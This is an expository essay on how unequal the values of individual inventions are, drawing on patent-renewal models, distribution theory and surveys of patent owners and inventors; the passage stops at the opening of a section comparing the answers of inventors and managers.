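# How unequal the value of single inventions is, and what that implies for technological progress

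## What it means for a few inventions to hold most of the value

Some inventions give rise to whole industries, while most earn their owners little or nothing. When researchers rank inventions by value, a small share at the top usually accounts for most of the total. This matters to anyone who measures innovation by counting patents, because a count gives a minor improvement the same weight as a founding discovery. Lanjouw, Pakes and Putnam (1996), in *How to Count Patents and Value Intellectual Property*, treat this as the main obstacle to measuring innovation with patent records. The concentration of value also matters to forecasters, because progress should be fairly steady when a technology advances through many small inventions, but should come in jumps at unpredictable times when it advances mainly through a few large ones.

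The claim that a few inventions hold most of the value is vague, and the evidence for it is hard to interpret without some definitions. "Value" can mean the owner's profit or the benefit to everyone, and two sets of inventions can look equally lopsided but differ enormously in how much their very top inventions are worth.

### Patents and the inventions behind them

A patent is an exclusive right to an invention, which may be a product or a process. For a limited period, generally 20 years from the filing date, nobody else may make, use, import or sell the invention without the owner's consent. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and related rights, lists the usual conditions for a patent in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The invention must be new, must not be obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, and must have some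 industrial use. The applicant must also describe it well enough for such a person to reproduce it, and the patent office publishes the description. The right holds only in the country or region that granted it. Owners have to watch for infringers themselves and generally pay a renewal fee every year or so to keep the patent in force.

Patents and inventions do not match one for one. A laptop can contain hundreds of inventions, and one invention can have patents in a dozen countries, which economists group together as a patent "family". Many inventions have no patent at all, because the owner prefers secrecy or the law rules them out. Many countries refuse patents on scientific theories, mathematical methods and computer programs. Even when one patent covers one invention, Higham, de Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2021) point out in *Patent Quality* that the patent's legal scope can reach well beyond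 what the inventor made, so a modest invention can have a very strong patent.

An invention's value is also distinct from the size of its technical advance. According to WIPO, most patents cover improvements to existing inventions, such as a second or third generation of a product that works more cheaply or efficiently. A small improvement to a product that sells by the million can be worth far more than a major improvement to one that almost nobody buys.

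### Four meanings of size

The *private value* of an invention is the profit it brings its owner. *Private and social functions of patents* (Gambardella, 2023) defines a patent's value to its owner as the sum of its discounted profits, the standard definition for an economic asset. Discounting means that a dollar of profit ten years from now counts for less than a dollar today.

A firm would usually earn part of that profit without a patent, since it may have a head start over its rivals or a process that is hard to copy. The *value of the patent right* is only the extra profit from holding the patent, which Lanjouw and colleagues express as the difference between the returns with and without protection. Arora, Ceccagnoli and Cohen (2008), in *R&D and the patent premium*, express it as a ratio. If an invention would earn v without a patent and x times v with one, x is the "patent premium"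 and the value of the right is (x − 1)v. The premium can be below 1 because filing costs money and reveals to competitors how the invention works. A firm that expects to lose more from disclosure than it gains from exclusivity is better off not filing.

*Social value* is the benefit to everyone, including users and later inventors. It can be much higher or lower than private value. Higham and colleagues describe a patent that is extremely valuable to its owner but harms the wider economy. They also describe a groundbreaking patent that earns its owner little because competitors quickly build on or around it, but that benefits society a great deal.

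Finally, the *performance gain* is the factor by which an invention improves a technical measure such as cost, speed or efficiency, and it is not measured in money.

A hypothetical example shows how much the four measures can differ. Suppose a small firm develops a coating for refrigeration compressors that cuts their electricity use by 5%. The performance gain is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Over the life of the coating, customers save $400 million on electricity and pay the firm $60 million, half of which covers the cost of production (all sums discounted). The private value is the remaining $30 million. Without a patent the firm would still have earned $22 million, because rivals would have needed a few years to work out the process, so the value of the patent right is $8 million and the patent premium is about 1.4. Customers gain $340 million after paying the firm. Engineers elsewhere adapt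 the coating to ships' pumps and create another $130 million of benefit. The social value is the sum of these two benefits and the firm's profit, or $500 million.

The numbers can also change independently. If the coating fitted only a rare type of laboratory freezer, the performance gain would still be 1.05, but the sums of money would be close to zero. If a rival found a way round the patent after a year, the firm's profit would fall, but the social value might well rise.

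A finding about one measure of an invention's size therefore does not carry over to another. A thousand inventions with identical performance gains could have very unequal private values because some serve much bigger markets. Profits also add, whereas successive performance gains multiply, so ten 5% gains in a row make a machine about 1.6 times as good.

### Skew and heavy tails

Here, a distribution is *skewed* when a few large values pull the mean far above the median. If nine of ten patents are worth $10,000 each and the other is worth $10 million, the median is $10,000 and the mean is just over $1 million. Someone who buys one at random will most likely get a patent worth about a hundredth of the mean.

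A *heavy tail* concerns only the far end of the distribution. It means that very large values become rare more slowly than they would under an exponential distribution. Under an exponential distribution, every extra million dollars of value eliminates the same fraction of the inventions that are left. Under the heavy-tailed distributions in common use, the fraction eliminated gets smaller further out. Maleki Almani (2025), in *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics*, gives the formal condition: for every positive number s, the product of exp(sx) and P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, where P(X > x) is the chance that a value exceeds x. (Some writers keep the term for distributions with infinite variance, which is a stricter requirement.)

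A distribution can be skewed without having a heavy tail. The exponential distribution is skewed, with a mean about 1.4 times its median, but its tail is not heavy, because a heavy tail is defined as one that falls off more slowly than the exponential's.

### The lognormal and the Pareto

Two heavy-tailed distributions dominate the discussion of inventions.

A quantity is *lognormal* when its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. If the logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the median of the quantity is exp(μ). Its mean is exp(μ + σ²/2), a standard result that appears in *Measuring social inequality with quantitative methodology* (2014). Dividing one by the other gives

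mean / median = exp(σ²/2).

The spread σ controls the skew, which rises steeply as σ increases. The mean is 1.6 times the median at σ = 1, 7.4 times at σ = 2 and 90 times at σ = 3. At σ = 3, only about 7% of inventions are worth more than the mean.

A *power law* or *Pareto* tail has the form

P(X > x) = (x_min/x)^α for every x above x_min.

The exponent α is the *tail index*. Doubling x divides the chance of exceeding it by 2^α, whatever the starting value. With α = 1.2, about 44% of the inventions worth more than $1 million are worth more than $2 million, and about 44% of those worth more than $100 million are worth more than $200 million. The lognormal tail instead thins out faster and faster, though never as fast as an exponential one. With σ = 2, 73% of the inventions above the median are also above twice the median, but only 26% of those above a thousand times the median are also above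 two thousand times the median.

According to *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. Usually only the values above some x_min do, and choosing x_min takes judgement. Reported exponents may also not be directly comparable. The probability density of a Pareto distribution with tail index α falls as x to the power −(α + 1) (*On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution*, 2025), and some papers quote α + 1 instead of α. A "power law with exponent 2.2" in those papers has a tail index of 1.2.

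The tail index α also determines which moments of a Pareto distribution are finite. The moment of order m is the average of X^m, and it is finite only if m is less than α. The mean is the first moment, and the variance depends on the second. Both are finite if α is greater than 2. If α is greater than 1 but no greater than 2, the mean is finite and the variance is infinite. If α is 1 or less, even the mean is infinite. Every moment of a lognormal distribution is finite, however large σ is.

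Any actual list of inventions has an average, but if the distribution of their values has an infinite mean, that average never settles down as the list grows. Every so often, a new value is large enough to pull the average up again, so the average of one sample is a poor guide to the average of the next. If the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, the average does settle, but slowly and erratically. *Income and wealth distribution of the richest Norwegian individuals* (2016) recommends describing Pareto data by quantiles, such as the median or the 99th percentile, because they are always finite.

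In a Pareto population of size N, the ratio of the largest value to the median grows as N^(1/α), according to *Power-laws in economy and finance*. Going from ten thousand inventions to a million multiplies that ratio by about 5 if α is 3, and by about 46 if α is 1.2.

### How much the top holds

The *top share* is the fraction of total value that belongs to the most valuable 1% or 10% of inventions. It has a closed-form formula under both distributions.

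For the lognormal, the usual starting point is the Lorenz curve, which gives the share of the total held by the bottom fraction q of the population. *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019) states it as Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − σ), where Φ(y) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below y and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. Setting q = 1 − p and subtracting the result from one gives the share of the top fraction p:

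lognormal top share = Φ(σ − z), with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p).

The value of z is about 2.33 for the top 1% and about 1.28 for the top 10%. For a given group, the share of total value depends only on σ, not on the currency or the general level of value.

For the Pareto distribution with α above 1, a fraction p = (x_min/x)^α of inventions lies above x, and those inventions hold a fraction (x_min/x)^(α − 1) of the total value. Eliminating x gives

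Pareto top share = p^(1 − 1/α).

At α = 3 the exponent is 2/3, and 0.01^(2/3) is 0.046, so the top 1% holds about 5% of the value. At α = 1.2 the exponent is 1/6, and 0.01^(1/6) is 0.46, so the top 1% holds about 46%. The "80/20 rule", in which a fifth of the population holds four fifths of the total, corresponds to α of about 1.16. If only the tail is Pareto, the formula gives shares of the value of inventions above x_min, not of the total. The formula fails when α is 1 or less, because the largest values then dominate the total. A few inventions would keep a sizeable fraction of all value no matter how many others were added.

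| Distribution | Mean / median | Top 10% holds | Top 1% holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 1.6 | 39% | 9% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 7.4 | 76% | 37% |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 90 | 96% | 75% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 1.2 | 22% | 5% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 1.4 | 32% | 10% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 1.9 | 46% | 22% |
| Pareto, α = 1.2 | 3.4 | 68% | 46% |

A distribution can have a heavy tail without putting much of the total value at the top. A Pareto distribution with α = 3 has a heavy tail, but its top 1% holds slightly less of the total than the top 1% of an exponential distribution, which has no heavy tail and a top share of 5.6%. A higher ratio of mean to median also doesn't always mean that the top holds more. The ratio is twice as high for a lognormal distribution with σ = 2 as for a Pareto with α = 1.2, but the top 1% holds a smaller share under the lognormal.

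Two distributions can give the top 1% of inventions the same share of total value but differ widely at the extremes. The top 1% holds 46% under both a lognormal with σ of about 2.24 and a Pareto with α = 1.2. The most valuable one in a million, however, holds 10% of all value under the Pareto and about 0.6% under the lognormal. Estimating how large the next great invention could be therefore requires knowing which shape is right, and researchers still dispute it.

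With either shape, if σ is large or α is not far above 1, a single invention can outweigh thousands of others. Yet many performance curves, which plot a technology's cost or performance over time or cumulative output, look smooth. This is puzzling because such unequal inventions would seem to produce long flat stretches while only minor ones arrive, and a jump whenever a great one does.

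## Evidence from the fees owners pay to keep patents alive

Owners seldom sell their patents, so economists have few market prices with which to measure how much patents differ in value. Renewal fees are a partial substitute. The yearly fee starts low and rises with the patent's age, and the patent lapses for good when the owner stops paying. A sensible owner pays only if further protection is worth more than the fee, so each payment is evidence of the patent's value. Patent offices hold records of these decisions for millions of patents, including worthless ones that a study of successful inventions would miss.

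### From fees to a distribution of values

Suppose a patent office charges yearly fees that reach the levels below, and the following shares of owners still pay. All the numbers are invented.

| Age of patent | Fee that year | Owners who pay | Initial yearly return needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | $100 | 70% | $169 |
| 10 | $250 | 40% | $717 |
| 15 | $500 | 19% | $2,428 |
| 20 | $800 | 8% | $6,580 |

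At age 10, 40% of owners pay the $250 fee. A year of protection at that age must therefore be worth at least $250 for 40% of the patents and less for the other 60%. The other three ages give similar thresholds, but at different stages in the patents' lives. To compare them, suppose the yearly return from protection shrinks by 10% a year as rivals catch up. A patent that returns $250 at age 10 must then have started at 250/0.9^10, or $717 a year. The last column repeats this calculation for each age.

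These four points show that the distribution is skewed. The median patent returns between $169 and $717 in its first year, and 8% of patents return more than $6,580. A lognormal distribution with a median of about $450 and a σ of 1.9 reproduces all four shares to the nearest percentage point. A patent's value is the sum of its yearly returns, minus fees, until its owner stops paying. At a discount rate of 10%, a patent that returns $1,000 in its first year is worth roughly $4,000 before fees.

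### A model with a fixed rate of decay

Schankerman and Pakes (1985), in *Estimates of the Value of Patent Rights in European Countries*, applied this reasoning to almost all the patents taken out in Britain, France and Germany after 1950. They assumed that owners know from the start what protection will bring in each year. Patents differ in their initial return R₀, but all returns decay at the same yearly rate δ. If C_t is the fee at age t, the owner renews when

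R₀(1 − δ)^t ≥ C_t.

If R₀ is lognormal with parameters μ and σ, the share of patents that have lapsed by age t, written L_t, satisfies

Φ⁻¹(L_t) = [ln C_t − t ln(1 − δ) − μ] / σ,

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The right-hand side is linear in the logarithm of the fee and in age, so the parameters come from fitting a regression. The coefficient on the log fee is 1/σ. If a large increase in the fee causes few extra lapses, values must be widely spread. The coefficient on age then gives δ. Separating the two effects requires fees that do not rise by the same percentage every year, since otherwise age and the log fee would move in lockstep.

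Schankerman and Pakes tried the lognormal, the Weibull and a Pareto-type distribution for initial returns, and the lognormal fitted best in Britain, France and Germany. For patents applied for in 1970, they estimated σ, the standard deviation of log initial returns, at 1.57 in Britain, 1.93 in France and 1.47 in Germany. Returns decayed by 19% a year in Britain, 10% in France and 12% in Germany. The lognormal formula implies that the top 1% of patents account for 22% of initial returns in Britain, 35% in France and 20% in Germany. Their share of total value must be somewhat higher, because less valuable patents lapse sooner and lose a larger share of their returns to fees.

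These figures leave out the first years of a patent's life, when the fixed-decay model works badly. Schankerman and Pakes started at age five in Britain and France and at age three in Germany. In those early years, the patent offices refused some French and British applications, and some owners were still finding out whether their ideas had any commercial use.

### Renewal as an option

Pakes (1986), in *Patents as Options*, built a model for owners who are still finding out. Someone who pays this year's fee gets this year's return and also the right to decide again next year. That second benefit is an option, and it can be worth having even when the current return is close to zero. If V(a) is the value of a patent just before the fee falls due at age a,

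V(a) = max{0, r_a + βE[V(a + 1)] − c_a}.

Here r_a is the current return, c_a is the fee, and β is the discount factor, which Pakes set at 0.9. The term E[V(a + 1)] is the expected value of the patent next year, given what the owner knows now. The zero stands for letting the patent lapse.

Under the fixed-decay model, an owner would not pay $60 to renew a patent that earns $20 this year. But if there is a 5% chance of finding a use for the invention within the year that makes the patent worth $5,000, the option is worth 0.9 × 0.05 × $5,000, or $225, and renewal is worthwhile. An owner who renews in the early years may therefore not yet be earning more than the fee from protection. The option loses value as the patent ages and is worth nothing at the last renewal.

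In Pakes's model, initial returns follow a lognormal distribution. Each year, an owner's efforts to exploit the invention can have one of three results. The owner may learn that it will never make money, which is less likely the more the patent already earns. The owner may learn nothing new, in which case the return decays. Or the owner may find a better use, with a return drawn from an exponential distribution. These draws tend to get smaller as the patent ages, so the best discoveries tend to come early. The resulting lapse rates can't be calculated from a formula, so Pakes simulated 20,000 patents at a time and adjusted seven parameters until the simulated lapses matched the real ones.

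Pakes's records covered about a million patents in France, nearly as many in Britain and about 450,000 in Germany. The model left only 1.4% of the variance in lapse rates unexplained in France and 0.6% in Germany. A fixed-decay model fitted to the same data had about twice the mean squared error and could not explain why few French owners dropped out at first but many more did over the next few years, when the fee had hardly changed. Pakes gave little weight to his British estimates because Britain charged no fee before a patent reached age five, so the records missed the years that mattered most for learning.

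In France, according to these estimates, about 18% of owners found a more profitable use in the first year, and 6% learned that their idea was worthless. The average annual return on patents still in force rose from $380 to $1,415. Owners had essentially finished learning by the time their patents were five years old. Much of the inequality among patents therefore arises after the application, and owners often can't tell when they file that a patent will be very valuable. Pakes concluded that a single firm's profits should occasionally jump without a prior rise in its patenting. He expected a stable relation between patents and profits only in very large aggregates.

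### Estimates by country and technology

Schankerman (1991), in *How Valuable Is Patent Protection?*, returned to the fixed-decay model, using French records divided by technology. The table compares his results with the earlier ones, in 1980 US dollars. Figures marked "at least" in the last column assume that every patent in the top 1% is worth only as much as the least valuable patent in that group. Schankerman calculated his top shares this way, and the same method gives the minimum shares for the three national estimates from 1970.

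| Patents | Model | Median | Mean | 99th percentile | Top 1% holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, 1970 | Fixed decay | $1,900 | $7,000 | $82,000 | at least 12% |
| France, 1970 | Fixed decay | $900 | $6,700 | $102,000 | at least 15% |
| Germany, 1970 | Fixed decay | $5,700 | $19,100 | $208,000 | at least 11% |
| France, 1951–79 | Option | $500 | $5,600 | $67,000 | 16% |
| Germany, 1952–72 | Option | $6,300 | $16,200 | $118,000 | 10% |
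| French pharmaceuticals, 1970 | Fixed decay | $1,600 | $4,300 | $52,000 | at least 12% |
| French chemicals, 1970 | Fixed decay | $1,600 | $5,000 | $70,000 | at least 14% |
| French mechanical, 1970 | Fixed decay | $2,900 | $15,100 | $322,000 | at least 21% |
| French electronics, 1970, without Japanese owners | Fixed decay | $3,200 | $19,800 | $481,000 | at least 24% |

The mean is between two and a half and eleven times the median in every row. In Pakes's French estimates, the top 5% of patents hold 48% of the value and the bottom half holds less than 2%. German patents look more equal, with 31% for the top 5% and 7% for the bottom half. Much of that difference comes from how the two patent offices granted and recorded patents. Germany granted only about 35% of applications, and its records contain only granted patents. France granted 93%, and its records contain every application, including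 many nearly worthless ones that pull the French median down.

The differences between technologies are just as large. Schankerman estimated σ for initial returns at about 1.4 in pharmaceuticals and 2.4 in electronics with Japanese owners included. By the lognormal formula, the top 1% of patents would hold 17% of initial returns in pharmaceuticals and about half in electronics. His minimum shares may therefore considerably understate the concentration.

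Jean Lanjouw found a similar spread in Germany. She fitted an option model to four technology groups, adding the condition that protection has value only if the owner would go to court to defend it. Lanjouw and colleagues report that her mean values ranged from 17,500 to 49,700 marks per patent at 1975 prices, and that values within each group were again considerably skewed. Owners did most of their learning in the first four years and all of it within seven, much as Pakes had found.

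### Nobody observes the top

The highest fee in Schankerman's French records was about $400 a year, yet he estimates the 99th percentile of the value of patent protection in electronics at $481,000. An owner whose protection brings in $1,000 in the final year pays the same $400 as one whose protection brings in $1 million, so their patents look identical in the records.

The invented office from the start of the section has the same problem. Its records put a lower limit on the returns of the 8% of patents whose owners pay every fee, but no upper limit. Under the lognormal fitted above, these patents start with an average return of about $24,000 a year. A Pareto tail with α = 1.2, attached at $6,580, would give an average of $39,500 and match the four observed shares equally well. The two distributions differ more for the most valuable patents. One patent in 100,000 would start above about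 $1.5 million a year under the lognormal and $11.5 million under the Pareto.

Published estimates differ for the same reason. The top 1% of German patents account for 10% of the total value in Pakes's model and at least 20% under the lognormal distribution that Schankerman and Pakes fitted. Both models fit the lapse rates closely. Pakes drew the returns from newly found uses from an exponential distribution, which has no heavy tail, and these draws produce most of his large values. The most valuable of his 20,000 simulated German patents was worth $419,000, only 26 times the mean. Pakes warned that other models might fit as well as his and have quite different implications.

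Lanjouw and colleagues note that estimates also differ for patents that owners renew to the legal limit. These are worth on average about 50% more than patents that lapse a year earlier in Lanjouw's German estimates, and about 100% more in Pakes's. The models' estimates are closer for patents that lapse earlier, where the fee that the owner refused to pay sets an upper bound on the value of renewal.

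Sampling error also makes the highest values uncertain. For mechanical and electronic patents, the standard error of Schankerman's estimate of the 99th percentile is larger than the estimate itself. When he added Japanese-owned patents to the electronics group, the estimate rose from $481,000 to $2.0 million, with a standard error of $5.0 million.

Schankerman and Pakes tested how much their extrapolation mattered by dropping the last one, two or three years of renewals, which left them with even less information about the most valuable patents, and fitting the model again. The estimated mean moved by about 10% at most in France and Germany, but in Britain it rose by almost a third when they dropped three years. These results give some reassurance that the lognormal describes the observed range consistently, but they can't show that it still holds at values hundreds of times higher than any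 fee.

The option model offers another way to learn about the most valuable patents, because owners may pay a small fee now in the hope of a large return later. Pakes and Simpson (1989), in *Patent Renewal Data*, worked out what renewals can reveal without assuming a distribution of returns. If governments varied their fees without limit, renewals would reveal the whole process that generates returns. With the fees that governments actually charge, early renewals reveal at most an average that mixes the current return with the expected size of large later ones. This average doesn't determine the shape of the tail, because a 1% chance of $1 million and a 0.1% chance of $10 million justify the same payment.

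Some conclusions need no assumption about the tail. If one group of patents is more valuable than another throughout the distribution, and both face the same fees, a larger share of the more valuable group should be in force at every age. Pakes and Simpson turned this into a statistical test and found clear differences between industries in Norway and Finland. The finding that many patents have low value also depends less on the chosen curve than estimates for the top do, because the owners of low-value patents refuse to pay fees of a few hundred dollars or less. Renewal records are therefore strong evidence that most patents are worth very little, but much weaker evidence of how much the best ones are worth.

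### The patent right is not the invention

Owners decide whether to renew a patent based on what they would lose if it lapsed, so their decisions reflect the value of the patent right. For the refrigeration coating, a renewal study could at best estimate one country's share of the $8 million that the right was worth, not the firm's whole profit or the social value.

Estimates of patent value can be a misleading guide to the value of inventions, as French drug patents show. Pharmaceuticals have the lowest mean value in Schankerman's estimates, although in surveys of firms they usually rank among the industries where patents matter most. He attributes this mainly to French price controls, which limited what a company could charge for a patented drug and so made a monopoly on it worth less. The controls probably also reduced the skew, because they held down profits on the most successful drugs.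 In the Norwegian and Finnish data, by contrast, pharmaceuticals were among the most valuable groups.

Schankerman estimated that patent rights across all four technologies were worth about 16% of the research spending behind the patents, or 24% of the part that companies paid for themselves. Most of the return on that research must then have come from other sources, such as a head start or secrecy.

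The skew of patent rights need not match the skew of inventions either. The right is worth (x − 1)v, where x is the patent premium and v is the profit without a patent. If v and x − 1 vary independently, the logarithm of the right's value has a larger variance than the logarithm of v, so renewal estimates overstate the inequality among inventions. But if the most valuable inventions have the smallest premiums, perhaps because they would sell well without a patent, the estimates may understate it. Renewal records alone can't show which is true.

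The estimates may also overstate or understate the value of the patent right itself. Schankerman points out that a patent application discloses the invention to rivals, so the owner depends on protection more after filing than before. Fees paid later therefore overstate what the patent system offered the inventor at the outset. Pakes and Simpson note that an application can keep competitors away even if the owner never renews, a benefit that renewal studies miss.

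### Counting countries as well as years

Inventors also reveal something about an invention's value when they choose where to file. Protection in ten countries requires ten applications and ten series of fees, which is a more demanding test of value than paying a renewal fee in one country. In Jonathan Putnam's model of this choice, which Lanjouw and colleagues describe, inventors file wherever the expected discounted returns exceed the costs of application and renewal. The number of countries in the patent family is therefore evidence of the invention's worldwide value. This number is available within a few years of the first filing, while a full renewal history takes up to two decades.

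In Putnam's estimates, a patent family covering four countries is worth about one and a half times as much as one covering three, and each extra country continues to raise the value by a roughly constant percentage. Among inventions with applications in more than one country, the average German patent was worth about 277,000 marks at 1975 prices, compared with about 27,300 marks for all granted German patents in Schankerman and Pakes's estimates. Selection explains part of this tenfold gap, because only about 28% of inventions were filed in a second country, and the rest were mostly less valuable.

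Patent counts are more informative when combined with data on how long owners renew each patent and in how many countries they seek protection. Lanjouw and colleagues calculate that even simple weights based on renewals may remove half of the noise in patent counts as a measure of innovation. Using these weights, however, requires assuming that the average value of the inventions in each group is proportional to the average value of their protection. Owners also file abroad early, when many do not yet know what their invention is worth.

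Family size also has a ceiling as a measure of value. The largest families in Putnam's data covered 18 countries, and he estimated that they were about twice as valuable as families that covered 17. Estimated value rises just as suddenly for patents renewed to the legal limit, probably for the same reason. An invention worth protecting in every country on the list could be worth any amount above the minimum that justifies protecting it there. To find out what patents kept for the full term had earned, Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff planned to interview the owners of German patents that reached the end of their legal term in 1995.

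## Evidence from asking owners and inventors

Scherer and Harhoff carried out their plan with the economist Katrin Vopel, asking owners what their full-term German patents had been worth (Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel, 1997, *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*). Economists later asked inventors a similar question in two much larger surveys. Surveys can capture the very high values that renewal fees miss, because an owner can report 50 million marks as easily as 50,000. But respondents may not know the value, or may exaggerate it.

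### A hypothetical sale

The German owners had to imagine that it was 1980, that they already knew how much profit the invention would make, and that a serious buyer wanted the patent. After the sale, the buyer would be free to enforce the patent against anyone, including the seller. The owners then stated the lowest price they would have accepted.

That last condition brings the answer close to the private value of the invention. If the patent on the refrigeration coating lapsed, the firm would lose $8 million but could keep selling the coating. If the firm sold the patent, the buyer could charge it for using its own coating or stop it from using the coating at all, so the firm should ask for close to the full $30 million.

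### German patents that reached full term

The survey covered 772 patents of German origin and 222 of American origin. Each came from an application filed in Germany in 1977 and stayed in force until 1995, which cost 16,075 marks in renewal fees. Respondents chose among value classes that started at 40,000 marks and ended with one for everything above 50 million. The researchers also interviewed owners of some of the most valuable patents.

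Five of the 772 German patents accounted for 54% of the total value, according to Gambardella. *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) estimates that the top 10% accounted for 88% of the value among the German patents and 81% to 85% among the American ones. Harhoff and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted these values best.

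Owners had paid fees for 18 years to keep each patent in the sample, so value must be even more concentrated among all patents. If full-term patents were a tenth of the total and the rest were worthless, about one patent in 1,500 would account for that 54% of the value.

The result depends heavily on a few very large answers. Gambardella calculates an average of 4.4 million marks, or about 2.3 million euros, by valuing every patent in the open class at 75 million. At that value, five patents would hold only about 11% of the total. The 54% share must therefore come from much higher values for at least some of them, and Scherer and colleagues mention one German patent worth a billion marks.

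### Two surveys of inventors

The PatVal-EU survey, funded by the European Commission, covered European Patent Office patents with first filing dates between 1993 and 1997. *Everything you Always Wanted to Know About Inventors (But Never Asked)* (Giuri, Mariani and colleagues, 2006) reports that the research teams contacted the inventors of 27,531 patents in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom, and received answers for 9,017. They chose inventors over managers because a patent document gives the inventor's name and address, while finding the right manager for each of thousands of patents was impractical.

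In the survey reported in *The Value of European Patents* (Gambardella, Giuri and Mariani, 2005), inventors estimated the lowest price at which the owner would have sold the patent on the day of grant, had the owner known everything known by the time of the survey. They picked one of ten price classes, each about three times as high as the one below, from less than €30,000 to more than €300 million. They valued 68% of the patents at less than €1 million and 7% at more than €10 million.

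The follow-up survey, InnoS&T, covered 23,044 European patent applications from 2003 to 2005, with inventors in 20 European countries, Israel, Japan and the United States. The 15,311 inventors who answered used the same ten classes, but this time they valued the whole set of technically connected patents that included the sampled patent. Nearly 60% of the patents were not technically connected to any others.

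### From classes to means and top shares

Each answer gives only a class, or range of values, so the exact mean and median are unknown. The researchers assigned each answer the midpoint of its class, took the logarithms of these midpoints, and calculated the logarithms' mean m and standard deviation s. They then treated value as lognormal with μ = m and σ = s, which determines the median, the mean, and the mode, or most common value, which is exp(m − s²).

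For PatVal, Gambardella gives a mean patent value of €3,138,600 and a median of €397,400, a ratio of 7.9. If values are lognormal, this ratio equals exp(σ²/2), so σ is √(2 ln 7.9), or about 2.03. The top 10% of patents would then hold Φ(2.03 − 1.28), or 77%, of the total value, and the top 1% would hold Φ(2.03 − 2.33), or 38%. The same calculation gives a σ of 2.4 for InnoS&T.

| Survey and unit | Answers | Mean | Median | Mode | σ | Top 10% holds | Top 1% holds |
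| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatVal, single patent | 8,217 | €3.1 million | €397,000 | €6,400 | 2.0 | 77% | 38% |
| InnoS&T, set of connected patents | 15,311 | €10.5 million | €591,000 | €1,900 | 2.4 | 87% | 53% |
| InnoS&T, average patent in the set | 11,760 | €4.6 million | €338,000 | €1,800 | 2.3 | 84% | 48% |

The last three columns are calculated from the fitted curves rather than observed directly. The modes also depend on the curve, because they lie far below €30,000, inside the lowest class, where the answers don't show which value is most common.

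Unused patents account for only part of the skew. Among 3,494 InnoS&T patents that large firms used in their own products or processes, the average value was €6.6 million and the median €260,000. Gambardella suggests that inventors can probably estimate the value of such patents more reliably because they have seen them in use.

### The open class at the top

The fitted curve can be checked against the PatVal answers themselves.

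| Value of patent | Share of answers | Share under the fitted lognormal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above €1 million | 32.3% | 32.5% |
| Above €3 million | 16.8% | 16.0% |
| Above €10 million | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| Above €30 million | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Above €100 million | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Above €300 million | 0.8% | 0.06% |

The curve matches the answers well up to about €3 million, but above that it predicts too few patents, and the gap grows with value. Inventors put about fourteen times as many patents in the top class as the curve predicts. This excess has little effect on the fit, even though the top few classes contain most of the total value. Taking logarithms shrinks the difference between a patent worth €300 million and one worth €3 billion, and fewer than one answer in a hundred falls in the top class.

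Top shares calculated directly from the classes are higher. Suppose every patent in the top class is worth the class minimum of €300 million, and every other patent is worth roughly the logarithmic midpoint of its class. The mean is then €6.3 million, twice the published figure. The top 10% of patents account for about 87% of the value, close to the 88% in the German survey, and the top 1% account for about 43%. If patents in the top class are worth €600 million on average, the share of the top 1% rises to 58%.

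The estimate of how concentrated value is therefore depends on whether about 60 inventors were right to put their patents in the top class. Some of those patents may protect very successful drugs, but a few careless or boastful answers would distort the total.

### Differences between fields

Value is highly concentrated in every field that InnoS&T covered. The shares in the table below are again calculated from curves fitted to Gambardella's means and medians for sets of connected patents.

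| Field | Mean | Median | σ | Top 1% holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanical engineering | €4.4 million | €410,000 | 2.2 | 44% |
| Consumer goods and construction | €5.9 million | €442,000 | 2.3 | 48% |
| Process engineering | €7.9 million | €544,000 | 2.3 | 49% |
| Instruments | €11.3 million | €663,000 | 2.4 | 52% |
| Electrical engineering | €9.2 million | €477,000 | 2.4 | 54% |
| All chemicals, including drugs | €28.4 million | €1,179,000 | 2.5 | 58% |
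| Biotechnology, pharmaceuticals and cosmetics | €37.2 million | €1,299,000 | 2.6 | 60% |

Drug patents differ from others mainly at the top of the value distribution. The median set in biotechnology, pharmaceuticals and cosmetics is worth about three times the median in mechanical engineering, but the mean is more than eight times as high. Pharmaceuticals also have the largest share of patents worth more than a few hundred million euros. PatVal shows a smaller difference, with 11.7% of patents in chemicals and pharmaceuticals worth more than €10 million, compared with 7.2% in the whole sample.

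These results reverse the ranking in Schankerman's French renewal estimates, where pharmaceuticals came last. French price controls probably explain part of the contrast, since a drug that earned little extra in France could still earn a great deal elsewhere.

Knowing a patent's field still doesn't help much in estimating its value. A later analysis of the PatVal answers, also titled *The Value of European Patents*, found that country, technology and a few indicators such as citations together explained only 11.3% of the variation in value.

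### Hindsight and pride

The survey questions required respondents to use hindsight, so the answers reflect how the inventions turned out. Real buyers in 1980 would have offered much more similar prices for the 772 German patents, because nobody yet knew which ones would succeed. Hindsight helps in measuring how unequal the values of inventions prove to be, but it makes the answers a poor guide to how unequal those values looked when firms were deciding what to fund.

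PatVal inventors had less hindsight than the German owners because they answered six to eleven years after the applications, when many patents could still run for another decade. Their answers therefore combine past profits with forecasts, which matters most for products that take a long time to reach the market.

Inventors may also overvalue their own work. Gambardella and colleagues argue that pride raises the average answer without changing the shape of the distribution much. This is correct if all inventors exaggerate by the same factor, since multiplying every value by 1.5 leaves σ and the top shares unchanged. But inventors of the least valuable patents may exaggerate more because, as Giuri and colleagues point out, it may be hard for them to admit that their invention is worth nothing. In that case the surveys would understate the gap between the least and most valuable patents.

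### Inventors against managers

The French team also sent the question about value to the organisations that had applied for the patents, which made it possible to test the inventors' answers. The team obtained usable answers from both the inventor and a manager for 354 patents.

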